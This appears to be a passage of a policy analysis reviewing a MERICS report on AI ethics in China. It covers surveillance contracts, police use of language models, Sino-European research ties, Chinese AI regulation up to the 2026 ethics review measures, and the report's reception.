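The economists then compared how much new software companies released before and after their first public security contract. They counted a contract as rich in data if it came from a city with above-median surveillance capacity, where the police would have more footage for the company to learn from. Companies with such contracts released on average two more commercial products and three more government products than companies without a government contract, and the effect lasted at least three years. The increase came straight after the first contract, which only partly rules out the possibility that better companies win more contracts. Sales of ordinary software for storing and transmitting data also rose, which is consistent with the companies suddenly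 handling much more data.

Companies seem to have known how valuable the data in these contracts was. According to CSIS, data-rich contracts attracted more bids, and lower ones. This is the most useful finding for Arcesati's argument because it shows what companies wanted through their behavior rather than their statements. They would accept less money from the police in return for data that helped them sell to other customers. That adds data to her list of political, financial and reputational incentives. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) goes further by describing the data as a subsidy to industry, though it notes that agencies and companies in other sectors did not yet share data as efficiently.

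The research also shows that cities and lower-level governments bought more AI than Beijing did. Their purchases of facial recognition for public security rose in the quarter after local unrest, but their purchases for other purposes did not. Places that had already invested in facial recognition for public security were less likely to have unrest later. Local officials have strong reasons to keep buying, since their careers depend partly on preventing protests. With many separate buyers, a company may risk less by refusing one of them than Arcesati's account of a single party-state implies.

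CSIS also cites other research in which private companies developed and offered services beyond what the government had asked for, which suggests they were not reluctant. But the analysis covers only facial recognition, ends in 2019 and does not compare companies with and without ethics codes. It therefore supports the claim that surveillance work paid well, but does not show whether AI ethics ever restrained a company.

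### From cameras to language models

More recent research finds similar incentives behind newer products. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, draws on tenders, company filings and job advertisements. It identifies iFlytek as a major supplier of systems based on large language models to the police, courts and prisons. Arcesati had already named iFlytek as a company whose speech recognition helped the police monitor minority languages.

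In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, ordered a platform to analyse 2,300 video sources. The supplier was Baidu, one of the first Chinese companies with AI ethics principles. The software had to spot illegally parked cars and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", and these alarms could go up to the district authorities. The tender did not specify which gatherings would set off an alarm. When one order combines parking enforcement and crowd control, a supplier can easily regard the whole job as city management.

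Ryan and colleagues also describe an incentive that does not depend on sales to the government. Chinese law requires online companies to censor what their users post, which creates demand for affordable censorship tools among smaller companies. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance developed AI tools for this purpose and sell them to other businesses, competing to make censorship cheaper.

Few customers want an expensive language model for Uighur or Tibetan, and most commercial models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, handle both languages too poorly for surveillance. The government is therefore funding models for the stated purpose of monitoring communications in these languages. This fits the incentives argument, since companies did not build the tools on their own when they had little to gain.

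DeepSeek's models have nevertheless spread through the security system. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using them, and the prison administration of Fujian province said it was using them to build profiles of prisoners. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an agency can run one without a contract or the company's consent. An ethics committee that reviewed sales would never see such a case. Ryan and colleagues have stronger evidence for what agencies ordered and announced than for how well any of it works, and they describe the use of generative AI in city surveillance as still early.

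### Research partners in Europe

Arcesati returned to the subject in MERICS's *AI entanglements*, which she wrote with three co-authors and with support from the German Foreign Office. The team collected 36,951 English-language papers on AI, published from 2017 to 2022, that had at least one author at a Chinese institution and one at a European institution. About 47 percent involved the United Kingdom. In 16,386 papers, or 44 percent, a Chinese co-author belonged to an institution that the military controlled or had close ties with.

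Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) give no comparable total for the police, but the annex to *AI Entanglements* lists seven examples. They found these by combining keywords such as "biometrics" and "emotion recognition" with a list of police bodies and civilian institutions close to them. For instance, a University of Lincoln researcher worked on monitoring negative mental states with co-authors who included someone from the Ministry of Public Security. Two of the seven papers, both on detecting abnormal behaviour in groups or crowds, linked the University of Huddersfield with a university in Xi'an that runs joint laboratories with the ministry.

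The examples prove that such partnerships existed, but not that the police used the results. Some of the topics are also ambiguous. One paper, with co-authors from Baidu and the University of Barcelona, reviewed a contest in "cross-ethnicity" face anti-spoofing, which means telling a real face from a photo or mask. Both an ethics committee and a police force running a checkpoint would want software that works equally well for all ethnic groups.

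Companies looked for European expertise too. Huawei researchers co-authored 534 papers with European partners in those six years, some on facial recognition. MERICS also heard that iFlytek had approached a European speech researcher about working together. The researcher took security advice, and the collaboration never happened.

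## Later regulation and the report's reception

When Arcesati finished her report, China had many AI ethics principles and few binding rules on AI. Regulators have since written many more rules, so readers can now check her claim about the gap between principles and practice against five years of law. They can also check her narrower prediction that new rules would restrict companies and leave the police mostly free.

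### Rules for companies

The Personal Information Protection Law, still a draft when Arcesati wrote, took effect in November 2021. It gave people rights over their data and allowed fines on companies of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover.

China still has no general AI law. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, write that the State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both promised a draft, but that more pressing economic problems pushed it aside. Regulators have instead written narrower rules as problems came up, often using the privacy law and two laws on cybersecurity and data security as the legal basis. The Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of AI regulation for companies, describe these among others:

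| Subject | In force | Examples of duties | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; no unreasonable price differences based on customers' habits | Services that push content to users in China |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label face swaps and artificial voices; get separate consent before editing a face or voice | Online services and their technical suppliers |
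| Generative AI | August 2023 | Keep records of where training data came from; deal with illegal output | Services open to the public |
| Labels on AI content | September 2025 | Put visible labels on content and hidden ones in its metadata | AI services and the platforms that spread the content |
| AI companions | July 2026 | No virtual intimate relationships for minors; step in when a user threatens self-harm | Services offering lasting emotional interaction to the public |

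Under the first three sets of rules, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In an interview published by the Stockholm research institute ISDP (2026), the interviewee attributes the rules on AI companions partly to public concern about apps such as MiniMax's Xingye. Arcesati described similar public pressure in the case of the face-swapping app ZAO.

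The internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the facial-recognition rules, which have been in force since June 2025. The rules deal with the question that the courts avoided in Guo Bing's case against the wildlife park. An organisation may not make face scans the only way to verify identity if another method would work, and it must offer an alternative to people who refuse.

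Rules for the other two sectors Arcesati discussed have developed along the lines she described. In March 2022 the medical-device regulator's review centre published guidelines for registering AI devices. In November 2023 four ministries opened a pilot scheme in which carmakers apply for approval to put more highly automated models on selected public roads.

### The ethics review measures of 2026

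In July 2021, a month after Arcesati's report came out, the science ministry called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up ethics committees. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, described this as the lightest of three approaches then competing within the Chinese bureaucracy, because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He thought it did not fit the government's increasingly hands-on treatment of technology.

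In 2023 China's science ministry and nine other departments made ethics review compulsory for sensitive research in all fields. According to CSET's translation of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, the requirement covered AI models that could manipulate public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger life.

The industry ministry then took the lead on AI, issuing measures with nine other departments. They took effect on 20 March 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026), an integrity bulletin that reprints the full Chinese text. The ministry announced them two weeks later. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a guideline, but they impose duties and refer to penalties.

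Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies must review their own AI research and development if it may pose ethical risks. The duty to set up an ethics committee follows the 2023 measures, which require one only where the research is ethically sensitive. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an unofficial translation, describes this duty somewhat too broadly, stating that all organisations developing AI must set up a committee. Organisations with no committee or an inadequate one, and developers who work on their own, must apply to a service centre, which reviews projects for others under government supervision.

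A review then goes through these steps:

1. The project leader submits a plan covering the algorithms, data sources, tests, expected uses and users, together with a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. At least five committee members meet, including specialists in AI, its applications, ethics and law. Two members are enough for low-risk projects and minor changes.
3. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, asks for changes and a new review, or refuses. It can extend the deadline in complex cases. Emergency reviews should normally take no more than 72 hours.
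4. The applicant has three working days to appeal. If the grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven working days.
5. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year as a rule, and can suspend or stop them.

The committee has to consider human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, traceability and privacy. Reviewers must ask, for example, how the developers chose their training data, whether they took steps against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation", whether users can intervene in the system, and whether logs record what happened at each stage.

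On paper, this fills two gaps that Arcesati found in healthcare. Reviews now cover bias, and they apply to technology firms that develop medical AI even though those firms are outside the health system. Companies must also register their ethics committees on a national platform and report on the committees' work every year. Megvii's ethics committee, by contrast, was voluntary.

Three kinds of system need a second review by outside experts:

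- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health
- models, apps and other systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

Provincial or national authorities appoint the experts, who have 30 days to respond. The committee then makes the final decision in light of their opinion and normally checks the project at least every six months.

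A large exception lets projects skip the second review if they already need registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process includes ethical requirements. MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's own explanation, presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. But services that can influence public opinion are the ones that must register under those rules, so the internet regulator's registration process will probably replace the outside experts for many of them.

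The measures set no fines of their own. Authorities are to punish violations under the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, so the penalty depends on which of these laws a company has also broken.

There is still little evidence that committees are doing this work. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces that have national pilot zones for AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists tasks including helping organisations set up committees, exploring service centres, carrying out reviews and turning the experience into technical standards. In August Vice Minister Xin Guobin said the authorities were organising reviews in multiple cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The article gives no figures for projects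 reviewed, changed or refused.

### Whether the rules bind the police

The privacy law covers the police. Its section on state bodies bars them from collecting or using more personal information than their legal duties require. But they don't need consent when carrying out those duties, and they don't have to notify people if doing so would interfere with them. The law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places where public security requires them, as long as there are clear signs. A company that breaks the law can be fined, while a state body that breaks it is ordered by a higher authority to correct its conduct, and the officials responsible may face discipline.

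This closely matches Arcesati's prediction. She thought the police could invoke national security or the public interest, but they may not need to, since the ordinary provisions on official duties already give them wide discretion.

Most of the rules on algorithms and generative AI don't cover the police because they regulate services offered to the public. 解 and colleagues note that the generative AI rules exclude research and internal use. A police bureau that runs one of DeepSeek's models on its own computers for its own officers would therefore seem to fall outside them without needing a special exemption.

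The ethics review measures do not name or exempt the police. They mainly cover research and development, so a police force that uses finished software on a crowd does not appear to need a review. The company that develops the software may well need one, and has to state the expected uses in its application. This is a change from 2018, when Huawei and Megvii tested a "Uyghur alert". A committee reviewing such a product today would have to ask what the developers had done to prevent discrimination.

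The committee would still belong to the company, though. The measures require companies to protect its independence, but its members would know who the customer was. They would also have to consider the project's "social value", and the measures protect public order, among other interests. A committee that wanted to approve the product could find grounds to do so. A minority-recognition tool would not automatically go to outside experts either, because neither facial recognition nor ethnic classification is on the list of activities that require their review.

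Two other provisions could help the police keep reviews in-house. Each government department supervises ethics reviews in its own system and can keep its own special rules if they are consistent with the spirit of the measures. The Ministry of Public Security could presumably use this for police research. The 2023 measures, which apply to anything the newer ones don't cover, also require people to handle matters of national security and state secrets "properly and in accordance with laws and regulations". This is too vague to count as an exemption, but officials could cite it as a reason to keep a sensitive project away from outsiders.

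### A smaller gap, or security first

The gap between principles and practice has clearly narrowed for companies. In 2021, Arcesati found few companies that had turned their ethics codes into procedures. Companies must now register committees, meet deadlines and file annual reports, and a principle such as fairness has become a set of questions that reviewers must consider.

While drafting the 2026 measures, officials also added privacy to the ethical principles and removed respect for intellectual property, which had appeared in the draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. Sheehan had warned in 2022 against dismissing Chinese AI regulation as a "fig leaf" for human rights abuses. The rules since then support his warning because they place many requirements on companies, regardless of what the police do.

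The same rules also fit Arcesati's view that security comes first. Regulators pay special attention to systems that can sway public opinion, which matter to a government worried about unrest, but no comparable attention to systems that sort people by ethnicity. CSET's introduction to the draft says one aim of the reviews is to ensure that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". That is CSET's interpretation, since the draft's list of risks mentions only "public order", which could also cover ordinary safety. The party-state will decide what "public order" means in practice, as with "societal security" in the Governance Principles.

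The two readings are about different actors, and both seem right. The evidence for the second is firmer, because the room left for the police is visible in the legal texts. The first is well supported as a description of the rules, but a committee that approves everything would satisfy most of those rules. Finding out whether companies behave differently would require records of projects that committees changed or stopped.

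### How others have used the report

The clearest scholarly use of the report is in Zhu's 2022 review of Chinese academic writing. Zhu calls the report "comprehensive" and cites it for the points that many actors shape AI ethics in China, that public pressure led to some regulatory changes, and that Chinese scholars take part in international exchanges.

The citations all draw on the half of Arcesati's argument about debate within China. This suits Zhu's aim of helping foreign readers understand Chinese discussions without treating AI in China as either a utopia or a dystopia. The citations are not evidence of support for the other half, on surveillance and conflicting incentives. The word "comprehensive" is praise for the report's coverage more than for its conclusions.

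Other researchers have reached similar views, apparently not in response to Arcesati's report. Qiao-Franco and van Beek conclude that AI policymaking in China is highly contested and involves many actors, despite the national government's influence, which is nearly the same as Arcesati's first finding. They also wrote for European policymakers, but they see openings for both business and dialogue, whereas Arcesati put more weight on export controls and caution.

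Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, come closest to a criticism. They object to the common picture of a top-down system in which the state uses AI for surveillance and control and co-opts private companies, while autocracy and innovation reinforce each other. They argue that central and local governments take a subtler and more collaborative approach. Arcesati also rejected the purely top-down picture, so the objection applies only to her account of companies with little power to refuse the state. Even there, a company may help shape policy and still depend on the government as a customer.

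The report appears to have received no full review, published rebuttal or official Chinese response, although a passing mention in a parliamentary paper or a Chinese journal would be easy to miss. Short think-tank reports often get no formal reply, so the lack of one is weak evidence of whether critics found the argument convincing.

### The sanctions on MERICS

China sanctioned MERICS on 22 March 2021, before the report was published, so the sanctions were not a response to it. MERICS said in reply that it would keep publishing fact-based analysis and seeking dialogue.

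An unofficial Chinese delegation that included a former ambassador later met MERICS while visiting Europe. According to Lo, in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*, the talks were understood to have covered ways to roll back China's sanctions on MERICS. But the visit coincided with the EU's decision to extend its own sanctions on China.

In spring 2025 China lifted its sanctions on members and committees of the European Parliament (European Parliament, *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*), but not those on MERICS. Agence Europe's *Beijing lifts sanctions against four MEPs* reported that academics and civil society organisations would probably stay on the list, and on 1 May Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) mentioned continuing restrictions on MERICS. There is no sign that China has lifted them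 since. The sanctions may have made Chinese scholars and officials more reluctant to discuss the institute's work in public, which could partly explain the lack of a Chinese response.

### The Shanghai and Shenzhen project

Arcesati returned to Chinese AI ethics in a talk on 26 April 2023, *AI Ethics and Governance in China*. She presented a working paper on the country's first local AI regulations, which Shanghai and Shenzhen had issued in autumn 2022. She planned to compare the two cities with each other and with the EU, and to look for ways each side could learn from the other.

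Arcesati's emphasis had shifted somewhat. She now credited the Chinese government with "remarkable steps" in regulating AI, and noted that the internet regulator was concerned about consumers and platform workers as well as the spread of information. She still called the outrage over mass surveillance and ethnic profiling justified, but added that it had made people abroad sceptical that China's ethical and political tradition could produce responsible AI. She wrote that misconceptions about AI and China's social credit experiments had even appeared in the EU's draft AI Act.

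Arcesati began the project with government texts, Chinese media coverage and local expert commentary, and planned to interview practitioners later. Her 2021 report had no accounts from people inside companies of whether an ethics rule had ever changed a product, and the interviews could have supplied them.
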